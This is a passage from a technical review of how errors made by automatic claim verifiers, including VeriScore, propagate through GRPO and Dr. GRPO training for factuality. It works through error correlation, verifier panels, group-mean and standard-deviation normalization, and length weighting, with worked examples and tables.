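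For a sample of 100 accepted and 100 rejected claims, these figures imply that the annotators would confirm 97 of the accepted claims and overturn 35 of the rejections, so the evidence would support 132 claims. VeriScore rejects 35 of those 132, a false-negative rate of about 27%. It accepts 3 of the 68 unsupported claims, a false-positive rate of about 4%. The paper does not report either rate.

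The result depends heavily on the equal split. The 300 claims were chosen to include about as many accepted as rejected ones, but the balance seems to have shifted among the 203 with agreed labels. An overall agreement of 84% is possible only if VeriScore accepted about 60% of those. The split differs again in real responses, so the table repeats the calculation for several shares of accepted claims, assuming that the 97% and 65% stay the same.

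| Claims | Share accepted | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 27% | 4% |
| The 203 agreed claims (inferred) | 60% | 19% | 6% |
| Biographies by the untrained model | 43% | 32% | 3% |
| Answers to other factual prompts by the same model | 68% | 15% | 9% |

That assumption is doubtful, because the share of correct rejections probably depends on how many claims are true. Even so, every row has far more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances. If the rates differ this much between biographies and other prompts, a single pair of error rates for VeriScore would be misleading.

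Another reason for caution is that the annotators often disagreed, and the claims they agreed on were probably the easier ones. They also treated a claim as unsupported when the evidence didn't settle it. Because they judged claims only against the retrieved evidence, the false-negative rate relative to the truth is likely higher.

The audit can't show whether errors cluster within responses, because it included at most one claim from each response. About a third of the rejections may be wrong in every response, or all the rejections may be wrong in a third of the responses and none in the rest. Both patterns would give the same 65%, but rho would be near zero in the first case and large in the second.

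### Do several verifiers help?

Taking the majority verdict of several verifiers corrects fewer of one verifier's mistakes when the others tend to make the same ones. The nine models in Kohli's study were worth only 2.18 independent votes, and 2.35 and 2.48 on two other sets of language-inference questions. On one of those two sets, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the majority of the nine. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent votes would have given.

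Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a somewhat less correlated panel. They built ten judges from five open models with two prompts each, and asked each judge which of two responses was better. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. On this dataset, judges that used the same model with different prompts shared slightly fewer errors than judges that used different models.

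More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Adding five open models to a group of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83, because strong and weak models tended to fail on different items. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so adding judges that are wrong more often can raise it.

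The average correlation between judges' votes can fall even as they make more errors together. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on selected items so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together. As they reversed up to 20% of the answers, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but majority decisions became less reliable. They also tried voting rules that discount agreement between similar judges, but none did better than a plain majority on samples from eight factuality datasets.

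Verifiers that read the same evidence may also fail together because that evidence is incomplete. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence for 215 claims that annotators had labeled as supported or refuted. On 76 claims, no model's final verdict was "not enough information", but on 26 claims at least seven of the ten gave that verdict. Calculating from the published counts, we would expect fewer than one claim with seven or more such verdicts if the models gave them independently at the average rate. The study did not check whether the evidence for these claims was complete, so the models may have shared a blind spot or may have been right that something was missing. If evidence was missing, a different search would help more than adding another model.

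### The correlation that nobody has measured here

All these panel studies compare different judges' errors on the same item. None of them measures rho, which is the correlation between one verifier's errors across the claims in a response.

Errors can be highly correlated between verifiers but uncorrelated within a response, or the reverse. Nine verifiers might all fail on the same difficult claims, but if those claims are spread evenly over thousands of responses, each verifier's errors within a response would be nearly independent. A panel would still add little. Or one verifier might confuse two people and misjudge a whole biography that the other eight check correctly. Its errors would be strongly correlated within responses, but a panel would remove most of them. So neither 2.18 nor 3.51 can be used as an estimate of the effective number of claims.

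None of the studies in this section reports rho for a claim verifier. Measuring it requires both human labels and verifier verdicts for several claims from each response. Factcheck-Bench has about seven labeled claims per response, and Wang and colleagues ran several verifiers on them. But they published accuracy pooled across all claims, which does not show whether the errors fell in the same responses.

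## Which verifier errors cancel when responses are compared within a group?

A verifier error affects what the model learns only if it changes how the responses in a group compare with one another. If a search engine fault lowers every score in a group by 0.10, the group mean also drops by 0.10 and every advantage stays the same. If the fault lowers only one response's score, that response looks worse than it is and all the others look slightly better.

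### What subtracting the group mean removes

To see what cancels, it helps to sort the verifier's errors by which responses they affect. For response i in a group,

score − true precision = c + bᵢ + eᵢ.

Here c is the prompt-wide part, which is the same for every response in the group. The response-specific part, bᵢ, affects many claims in response i but differs between responses. The term eᵢ is the average claim-level error described earlier.

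Suppose the prompt asks for a biography of a little-known painter. The web has few pages about her, so the verifier underrates all the responses (c). One response is mostly about her years as a teacher, which only a local newspaper covered, so the verifier underrates that response further (bᵢ).

The group mean contains c too, so subtracting it gives

advantage = (pᵢ − mean p) + (bᵢ − mean b) + (eᵢ − mean e).

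Subtracting the group mean removes the prompt-wide part of the error, however large it is. The other two parts remain, and they also affect other responses' advantages through the mean. In a group of G responses, an error of size b in one score changes that response's advantage by (1 − 1/G) × b and every other advantage by −b/G. These changes sum to zero because the advantages in a group always sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes.

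Subtracting the group mean removes useful shared rewards as well as shared errors. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) considers a reward that every response receives if any response in the group succeeds. This reward gives GRPO no training signal because it adds the same amount to every score.

Correlation between the errors of different responses can therefore help. If the errors in two scores each have variance v and a correlation of r, then

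variance of the error in the gap = 2 × v × (1 − r).

Correlation within a response (rho) increases v, while correlation between responses reduces 1 − r. The second effect also helps when researchers compare two language models on a benchmark. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions because their scores tend to rise and fall together. In one of his examples, this cuts the variance of the difference between their scores by a third. Wang points out that this variance can fall to zero when the correlation is perfect.

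In the earlier comparison of two forty-claim responses with a rho of 0.1, the verifier ranks them wrongly 23% of the time if the errors in the two scores are independent. If a single cause shifts both scores by the same amount, that shift cancels when the scores are compared. Only the averaged claim noise remains in the gap, and the rate of wrong rankings drops to 4%.

### Uniform error rates shrink the gap

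Few real causes of verifier error shift every score in a group by the same amount. Wrong rejections affect only true claims, so they can lower a response's score more when it contains more true claims. If the search engine returns poor results for the whole prompt, the best response may lose the most.

When both error rates are the same for every claim in the group, the expected score is FPR + J × p. Subtracting the group mean removes FPR as a constant and leaves

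expected advantage = J × (pᵢ − mean p).

Gupta and Joshi describe the same cancellation for a verifier that gives one verdict per answer. The error rates still matter because J depends on both. The table shows four responses checked by the verifier from the earlier examples (J = 0.7) and by the same verifier with its false-negative rate raised from 20% to 50% (J = 0.4).

| True precision | Advantage with perfect verdicts | Expected advantage, J = 0.7 | Expected advantage, J = 0.4 |
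|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.150 | +0.105 | +0.060 |
| 0.8 | +0.050 | +0.035 | +0.020 |
| 0.7 | −0.050 | −0.035 | −0.020 |
| 0.6 | −0.150 | −0.105 | −0.060 |

The order is right in every column, but the update gets weaker as J falls, and the noise in the scores doesn't necessarily shrink with it.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved a matching result for rewards of 0 or 1: uniform random errors multiply the expected Dr. GRPO gradient by J. They also trained small models on school mathematics problems with deliberately flipped rewards. Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% accuracy without errors, 69.4% with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, and 48.4% with rates of 40% and 50% (J = 0.1). Given both error rates, a training program can undo the shrinkage on average, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect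 Verifiers* (2025) also does, but it can't remove the random noise.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does to J

GRPO goes on to divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which verifier errors also change. For responses that are simply right or wrong, Rad and colleagues derived the expected difference in advantage between a right response and a wrong one:

expected gap = J/σ,

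where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards with the verifier's errors included. Without errors the gap would be 1 divided by the standard deviation of the correct rewards. Errors therefore multiply the gap by J × (standard deviation of correct rewards ÷ σ), which is also the factor that El Mansouri and colleagues found for the GRPO gradient.

The next table applies these formulas to a verifier with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%.

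| Share of responses that are right | Gap without errors | Gap with errors | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 0.47 |

J is 0.7 in every row, but GRPO keeps less than half of the gap when 90% of the responses are right. Error-free rewards would hardly vary on such an easy prompt, so most of the variation comes from the verifier's errors, and GRPO divides by that variation.

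The formula may also explain why two verifiers with the same J of 0.3 led to different accuracies in Rad and colleagues' programming experiment. The model started at about 13% accuracy. After training, it reached 16.0% with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, and 14.6% with one that accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.55 for the first verifier and 0.68 for the second, so the lead of correct programs over wrong ones is more than twice as large with the first. Rad and colleagues do not make this calculation, which assumes that all prompts are equally difficult.

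Both theoretical results concern a single right-or-wrong verdict per response, and the share of accepted claims behaves differently. If a response has so many claims that claim noise is negligible, its score is almost exactly FPR + J × p. J then shrinks the differences between scores and their standard deviation by the same factor, so it cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. In the group of four above, the GRPO advantages would be +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 with perfect verdicts, with J = 0.7 or with J = 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues note more generally that multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Real responses have a limited number of claims, and the remaining noise increases the standard deviation, so GRPO only partly makes up for a low J.

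### When error rates differ by topic

None of this protects the ranking if the verifier is better at checking one response's claims than another's. In an invented example, a prompt asks about a company. Response A describes its best-known product and has a true precision of 0.70. Response B describes the company's early years in a small town and has a true precision of 0.85. The verifier accepts 95% of true claims about the product but only 70% of true claims about the early years, because the web has less information about them. It accepts 5% of false claims on either topic. The expected scores are

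A: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.680

B: 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.6025.

If these two responses make up the whole group, A, the less accurate one, gets an expected Dr. GRPO advantage of +0.039 and B gets −0.039. Perfect verdicts would give −0.075 and +0.075. On average, the verifier underrates A by 0.020 and B by 0.248. Subtracting the group mean removes the average of these two errors, 0.134, but leaves errors of +0.114 in A's advantage and −0.114 in B's, which are large enough to reverse the ranking.

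More claims make this ranking worse. The table gives the probability that A scores higher, assuming independent errors and roughly normal scores. For comparison, it includes results for a verifier that accepts only 70% of true claims on both topics.

| Claims per response | A wrongly ranked first, 95% and 70% of true claims accepted | A wrongly ranked first, 70% accepted on both topics |
|---|---|---|
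| 10 | 69% | 30% |
| 40 | 85% | 15% |
| 100 | 95% | 5% |

The verifier in the right-hand column makes more mistakes, since it is no better on B's topic and much worse on A's. But it ranks the two responses correctly more often, because it underrates both. An improvement that helps only with well-documented topics could therefore raise a verifier's overall accuracy but make its comparisons less reliable.

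With the original verifier, B would need a true precision above 97% to win. Otherwise, the verifier would have to accept more than 79% of true claims about the early years.

Correlated errors within a response would make the outcome less predictable but wouldn't remove the bias. With a rho of 0.1, A would win only about 69% of the time even at 100 claims, because the effective number of claims can't exceed ten. A's expected advantage would still be +0.039, so over many such prompts the updates would favour well-documented topics.

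Differences in the false-negative rate usually matter more than differences in the false-positive rate, because most claims in a reasonably accurate response are true. At a true precision of 0.8, a ten-point difference in the false-negative rate moves two scores apart by 0.08, while the same difference in the false-positive rate moves them apart by 0.02. VeriScore's errors in the human audit were mostly rejections of true claims, so gaps in the evidence are probably the greater risk.

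The prompt also affects how much of a topic bias cancels. If every response covers the product and the early years in the same proportions, with similar precision on each, the verifier underrates them all by about the same amount. The bias distorts the comparison when a prompt such as "Tell me about this company" lets the model choose what to cover.

### Errors shared by a whole group in training

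In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested verifier errors that affect several verdicts together. They trained two models on Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, which resembles the share of accepted claims in a very short response. In each noisy run, every test result had a 10% chance of being reversed, but the runs differed in which results were reversed together. The table shows the error-free share of tests passed on separate problems at the end of training.

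| Results reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (no errors) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all responses in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all responses in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

For both models, errors shared by the whole group did less harm than errors that affected responses separately, though several figures come from only one or two training runs. It is unclear how much harm correlation within a response does. Reversing all of a response's results together was worse than reversing each one separately for GLM4, but slightly better for Qwen3.

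Unlike a constant added to every reward, the whole-group errors did not cancel. Reversing every result turns a reward of r into 1 − r, which changes the sign of every advantage, so the best response gets the lowest score. This happened in about one group in ten, and the rest were correct. Plesner and colleagues calculate that the average advantage is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.8 times its correct value. The errors were redrawn each time a problem appeared, so these runs did not test a verifier that repeats the same mistake because of a permanent gap in its evidence.

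A shared error can also remove the differences in reward within a group. Plesner and colleagues analyze a verifier that makes two random decisions for the whole group: whether to fail every test that the responses passed, and whether to pass every test that they failed. Suppose the probabilities are 20% and 10%. In 72% of groups it does neither, and the advantages are correct. In 2% it does both, which reverses the advantages. In the remaining 26% it does only one, so all responses get the same reward and every advantage is zero. On average, the advantages are 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 times their correct values, and this factor again equals J.

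### How strongly errors correlate within real groups

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) estimated the correlation between verifier errors on different responses to the same prompt. The data were 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, written by the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and checked by simple rule-based programs. The intraclass correlation was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56). By the design-effect formula, eight answers give as much information about the verifier's average error as 1.7 independent ones.

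The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A program that can't parse a certain kind of expression may reject it in all eight answers, much as a claim verifier might reject the same poorly documented fact in every response to a prompt.

GRPO depends on differences between responses' scores, not on the verifier's average error, so the effect of a shared error depends on whether it leaves any difference to learn from. Suppose five of eight answers are correct and the verifier rejects all five because they contain fractions. All eight answers score zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt. If the verifier accepts just one of the five, that answer gets a Dr. GRPO advantage of +0.875, and the other four correct answers get −0.125, the same as the three wrong ones.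 Training then makes those four correct answers less likely, even though the verifier's errors are less correlated than when it rejected all five.

Xin found some signs of the first pattern. All eight answers received the same reward in about 65% of groups, whereas about 9% of groups would have matching rewards if every answer to every problem had the same chance of passing. When Xin recalculated the advantages with different checking programs, switching from one program to another changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. Xin suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that shared errors may mostly make whole groups uniformly right or wrong.

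Differences in difficulty could produce much of this pattern. Even a perfect checker gives eight equal rewards when a problem is so easy that every answer is right, or so hard that every answer is wrong. Differences between problems could also produce much of the error correlation, because pooling problems with different error rates produces a positive correlation, as pooling the two kinds of biography did in the previous section. Xin warns about this but did not separate the two causes. The estimate also came from the programs' verdicts and the reference answers, not from the 5,556 answers people had labeled, so it is hard to tell a checker's error from a wrong answer by the model.

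Replacing the strictest verifier program, or outvoting it with more lenient ones, would remove many of the errors that a group of responses shares. On answers that were intervals or ordered lists, the strictest program agreed with human labels 64% of the time and a more lenient one 96% of the time. Xin therefore seems to go too far in arguing that adding more verifiers would not address the correlation at all, on the grounds that it arises within a single verifier's judgments.

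These results don't provide an estimate for factuality training, because the checkers compared short final answers with a reference and did not search for evidence, and Xin did not train a model. Gupta and Joshi cite the 0.53 with the same caution about difficulty and list the interaction between correlated errors and group size as unexplored.

If every pair of responses in a group of G has the same error correlation r, the error in a Dr. GRPO advantage has variance v × (1 − r) × (G − 1)/G. Because (G − 1)/G rises from 0.75 for four responses to 0.98 for 64, a larger group does not make any single advantage more accurate, although the update averages over more of them. A larger group does not remove a topic bias either. In the company example, if half the responses resemble A and half resemble B, A's expected advantage is +0.039 whether the group has two responses or 64.

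## What do dividing by the group's spread and by response length do to verifier noise?

If verifier errors are independent, a short answer has a noisier score than a long one. In principle, this difference in noise could train a model to prefer one length, even when all its answers are equally accurate. Whether this happens depends on what the training program does after it subtracts the group mean.

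### Subtracting the mean

In an invented example, a group has two answers, one with a single claim and one with ten. All eleven claims are true, and the verifier wrongly rejects each with 20% probability, independently of the others. Both answers have an expected score of 0.80, but the standard deviation of the score is 0.40 for the short answer and 0.13 for the long one. In Dr. GRPO, an answer's advantage is half the difference between its score and the other answer's.

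| Result | Probability | Average lead | Probability × lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-claim answer scores higher | 71.4% | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Ten-claim answer scores higher | 20.0% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Tie | 8.6% | 0 | 0 |

The short answer usually scores 1, against something like 0.8 for the longer answer. Otherwise it scores 0 and falls behind by a lot. The probability of a lead times its size equals the probability of a deficit times its size, so both answers have an expected advantage of zero. This holds for any number of claims and any group size, as long as the noise in each score averages zero. Noisy short answers then slow learning, but they don't push the model towards either length on average.

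*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* gives the general rule that when each reward depends only on its own response, subtracting the group mean multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G without changing its direction.

Noise that averages zero can still greatly change the outcome of a single training run. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 on arithmetic problems with randomly assigned rewards. One checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy. After 500 updates on its own stored answers, its accuracy had risen by an average of 13.7 points across 16 runs, and the best run had reached 57%. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so something else must explain the average gain. Mao and colleagues point to the starting checkpoint, because an earlier one gained only 2.9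 points from the same answers and rewards. Another proposal is that GRPO's limit on the size of each step favours behaviour that is already probable, but other researchers dispute this. The study measured accuracy, not length, but noise could presumably make length drift in a single run too.

### Dividing by the spread in a group of two

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the gap between the scores, which is also the size of both advantages before the division. GRPO therefore gives +1 to the higher score and −1 to the lower, whether the scores differ by 0.1 or 0.8.

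The small wins and large losses no longer balance. In the example above, the one-claim answer gets +1 in 71% of cases and −1 in 20%, so its expected advantage is +0.51, although it is no more accurate than the other answer. The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths and other probabilities that a claim passes.

| Claims in the two answers | Chance that a claim passes | Shorter scores higher | Longer scores higher | Expected GRPO advantage of the shorter |
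|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.8 | 71% | 20% | +0.51 |
| 5 and 20 | 0.8 | 48% | 42% | +0.05 |
| 10 and 40 | 0.8 | 49% | 44% | +0.04 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.2 | 20% | 71% | −0.51 |

Dr. GRPO would give an expected advantage of zero in every row.

The cause is skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution. At a pass rate of 0.8, a one-claim answer usually scores a little above its own mean and occasionally scores far below it. Scores based on many claims are spread more evenly around the mean. For a pass rate q and T independent claims, the skewness of the score is

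(1 − 2q) ÷ √(T × q × (1 − q)),

which is −1.5 for one claim, −0.47 for ten and −0.24 for forty when q is 0.8. At q = 0.5 it is zero for every length, and the preference disappears even though the short answer is still much noisier. Below 0.5 the skew changes sign, and the long answer benefits. A pass rate of 0.2 could arise if every claim is true but the web has almost nothing on the subject, so that the verifier rejects four claims out of five.

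GRPO's preference for shorter answers can outweigh a large difference in quality when one answer is very short. In a group of two, GRPO favours a one-claim answer that passes 80% of the time over a ten-claim answer until the longer answer's pass rate reaches about 97% per claim. Dr. GRPO favours the ten-claim answer as soon as its pass rate per claim exceeds 80%. But between ten and forty claims, an advantage of about one percentage point in pass rate is enough to cancel GRPO's preference. The effect is therefore mainly a risk when the model can shorten its answers to one or two claims.

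Correlated errors can keep scores skewed at any length. In the earlier example of mistaken identity, the verifier rejects 20% of true claims in most biographies but 90% in one out of twenty, an average of 23.5%. A very long biography of this kind has the same expected score, 0.765, as one for which the verifier always rejects 23.5% of true claims. But the first scores 0.80 in 95% of cases, so it nearly always scores higher than the second. In a group of two, GRPO would give the first an expected advantage of +0.90. GRPO thus favours an answer that occasionally has almost all its true claims rejected over one that always loses the same moderate share.

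### Larger groups

The preference persists in larger groups because unlucky scores increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Suppose half of a group's answers contain one claim each and the other half are so long that each scores almost exactly 0.80. If all the short answers pass, the standard deviation is 0.1. If they all fail, it is 0.4, so GRPO divides the large losses by a larger number than the small gains. A single verdict hardly changes the standard deviation of a big group, and dividing every advantage by nearly the same number can't create a preference.

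| Responses in the group | Expected GRPO advantage of a one-claim answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | +0.60 |
| 4 | +0.48 |
| 8 | +0.30 |
| 16 | +0.14 |
| 64 | about +0.02 |

These figures come from a calculation for the invented group at a pass rate of 0.8, not from a training run. Most of the preference remains at four responses per prompt, the number Chen and colleagues used in their factuality training, though they avoided the preference by using Dr. GRPO's advantages.

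A large group helps only if many responses contribute to its spread. If a group contains one one-claim answer and seven very long ones, nearly all the spread comes from the one-claim answer. Its GRPO advantage is +2.65 when its claim passes and −2.65 when it fails, for an average of +1.59. Noise in the other seven scores would reduce this average, but an unusually short answer in a group of long ones can still get a larger undeserved advantage than it would in a group of two.

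Dividing by the standard deviation can also change what the model learns even when the rewards contain no noise. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculated where training would settle when a model chooses between four options of different quality and gets a bonus for differing from the rest of its group. With groups of four, the probability of the best option settles at 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. The two probabilities are nearly equal with groups of six (0.813 and 0.814) but differ again with groups of eight (0.792 and 0.713). A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division came within 0.01 of the predictions for groups of four and eight. These numbers don't carry over to claim checking, because the bonus depends on the other responses, but they show that the effect of the division doesn't always shrink steadily as groups grow.

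### Groups without real differences

After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages in every group have a root mean square of 1, whether the scores differed by 0.3 or by 0.003, unless all the scores are equal. A group of equally accurate responses whose scores differ only because of verifier noise therefore has as much influence on the model as a group with large differences in accuracy.

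Suppose the usual verifier (a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%), with independent errors, checks two groups of four responses, with forty claims per response. In the first group, the true precisions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In the second, all four are 0.75, so any differences in score are noise. In Dr. GRPO, the typical size of an advantage is about 0.094 in the first group and 0.052 in the second, so the second group has a little over half the influence of the first. In GRPO, the two groups have equal influence.

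In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped this division because it "amplifies the noise in dense rewards". Dense rewards, such as the share of accepted claims, can take many values instead of just right or wrong. Their method, Darling, multiplies a quality score by a measure of how much a response differs from the others in its group. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Darling had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.2% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 48.7% for the GRPO baseline. But Darling also changed the reward, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the division.

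Without the division, a group with small differences in reward can only have a small effect. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, put this as a bound:

size of the task gradient ≤ C × standard deviation of the rewards,

where the task gradient is the part of the update that comes from rewards, and C is a constant. The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The gradient is an average of products, each an advantage times the direction that makes a response more probable, and such an average can't exceed the typical size of one factor times the typical size of the other. Before any division, the typical size of the advantages is the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO fixes it at 1, which removes the limit on groups that differ only by noise.

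The team also sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The task gradient grew with the variance, as the bound suggests, but the gradient stayed about the same for the usual penalties, which keep a model close to its starting point and its output varied. On prompts with almost no variance, the task gradient was still substantial but carried hardly any useful information. The team proposes training only on the prompts with the highest reward variance, which improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming.

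In claim checking, high reward variance is an unreliable sign of a useful prompt because verifier errors also raise it. The useful group above has an expected reward variance of about 0.012 (calculated with G − 1 in the denominator). A group of short, ten-claim responses that all have a precision of 0.75 has an expected variance of about 0.014, all of it noise. A filter that keeps high-variance prompts would tend to keep this group and discard the useful group of long responses.

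Dividing by the standard deviation can also help. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Yin and colleagues show that the variance of rewards within a prompt estimates the local curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the model's parameters change. A large step is likely to overshoot when curvature is high, so dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt a step of suitable size. They prove that training converges faster with this division than without it, under an assumption they call mild, and confirm the effect on synthetic tasks and school mathematics problems. As the previous section showed, dividing also partly makes up for a low Youden index. With a noisy verifier, however, the variance also reflects the verifier's errors. GRPO then takes a full-sized step on a prompt with equally good answers, which may need only a very small one because there is nothing to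 learn from it.

### Dividing by response length

GRPO also divides by response length, measured in tokens rather than claims. It averages the loss over each response's tokens before averaging over responses, so each token's weight is the response's advantage divided by its number of tokens. With an advantage of +1, each token has a weight of 0.005 in a 200-token response and 0.00125 in an 800-token response. With an advantage of −1, these weights are negative. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed constant instead, so tokens in responses with the same advantage have the same weight at any length.

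Dividing by response length doesn't turn zero-mean verifier noise into a preference for short or long answers. A response's length is already fixed when the verifier scores it, and zero-mean noise divided by a fixed number still has zero mean. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) gives an exact formula for the expected update under this weighting. The formula is linear in the reward, so zero-mean noise drops out, though the paper does not discuss verifier errors.

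Dividing by response length rescales a preference that already exists. In the earlier company example, the less accurate response A had an expected Dr. GRPO advantage of +0.039 because the verifier was more accurate on its topic, and B had −0.039. If A has 200 tokens and B has 800, dividing by length gives each of A's tokens about +0.0002 and each of B's tokens about −0.00005. A's undeserved reward is concentrated in fewer tokens, so it is four times as large per token as B's undeserved penalty. The same happens to the preference that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If the one-claim answer has 30 tokens and the ten-claim answer has 300, the expected advantages of +0.51 and −0.51 become +0.017 and −0.0017 per token.

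The division also changes which responses contribute most of the noise. Suppose every claim takes the same number of tokens and every token contributes equally to the variance of the gradient. Leaving the division by the standard deviation aside, the noise that one response adds to the update then has a variance proportional to

score variance × number of tokens × (weight per token)².

With independent errors, the score variance is proportional to 1/T, which offsets the number of tokens. Ten-claim and forty-claim responses therefore add equal amounts of verifier noise if all tokens have the same weight. Dividing by response length makes the ten-claim response add 16 times as much noise as the forty-claim one. With the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the forty-claim response adds 2.6 times as much noise as the ten-claim one under equal token weights, while dividing by length makes the ten-claim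 response add 6.2 times as much as the forty-claim one. So neither rule is less noisy for every mixture of responses, although the expected preference from noise is zero under both.

Dividing by length can turn a prompt-wide verifier error into a length bias if training doesn't use groups. Schwab studies methods that generate one response per prompt and subtract the average reward over many prompts. If the verifier underrates all answers to one prompt, they tend to get negative advantages whatever their quality. Dividing by length then gives the shortest answers the largest penalty per token, which pushes the model towards longer answers on prompts whose answers the verifier underrates and shorter ones on prompts whose answers it overrates. Using a separate group for each prompt avoids this bias if the error is the same for every response.

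### The dispute over length weighting

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that dividing by length distorts learning even when every reward is correct. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. A model that often fails can then reduce this penalty by writing longer wrong answers. Among right answers, the weighting favours short ones.

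*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that high accuracy should make responses shorter and low accuracy should make them longer. It describes this effect as "not very significant" in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within a step, but finds it much stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm. Evidence from trained models is suggestive at best. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers were considerably longer than right ones during GRPO training of the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but harder problems could produce the same pattern because they require longer reasoning and lead to more mistakes.

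The objection matters most when good responses have to be long. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to list every object in crowded images. A good response may list about 500 objects and take more than 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Early in training, the short responses were more likely to have positive advantages, and dividing by length amplified the push towards listing fewer objects. A detailed biography faces a similar problem if it scores slightly below a cautious two-sentence answer.

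Removing the division by response length creates a different imbalance. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analyze the rule that averages over all tokens in the group at once, which they attribute to both Dr. GRPO and DAPO, another GRPO variant. Under this rule, the responses with positive advantages and those with negative advantages each have influence proportional to their average length. If the good answers average 200 tokens and the bad ones 800, the bad ones have four times the weight, and training mostly pushes the model away from bad answers. Huang and colleagues call this sign-length coupling. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrong answers were longer, and the training loss drifted far above zero under token averaging but stayed near zero when they averaged within each response first.

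Their own rule averages over tokens separately for the positive and negative responses, then weights each average by the number of responses in that group. They compared the three rules on right-or-wrong problems with 16 responses per prompt. The table shows final accuracy averaged over six benchmarks.

| Training set and model | Average within each response (GRPO) | Average over all tokens | Balanced rule |
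|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced rule had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings but the highest peak accuracy in only two, so the claim that it consistently improves performance is too strong. Huang and colleagues argue that averaging over all tokens works better when lengths vary a lot but good and bad responses have similar average lengths, and that averaging within each response works better in the opposite case. The peak results for the two models mostly fit this account, although the differences are small.

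Another criticism concerns gradient variance. In *ΔL Normalization*, He, Luo and colleagues argue that large differences in response length make the gradient noisy and training unstable. They say the divisors used by GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO don't solve this problem, in some cases because they bias the estimate. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* likewise describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but increasing gradient variance.

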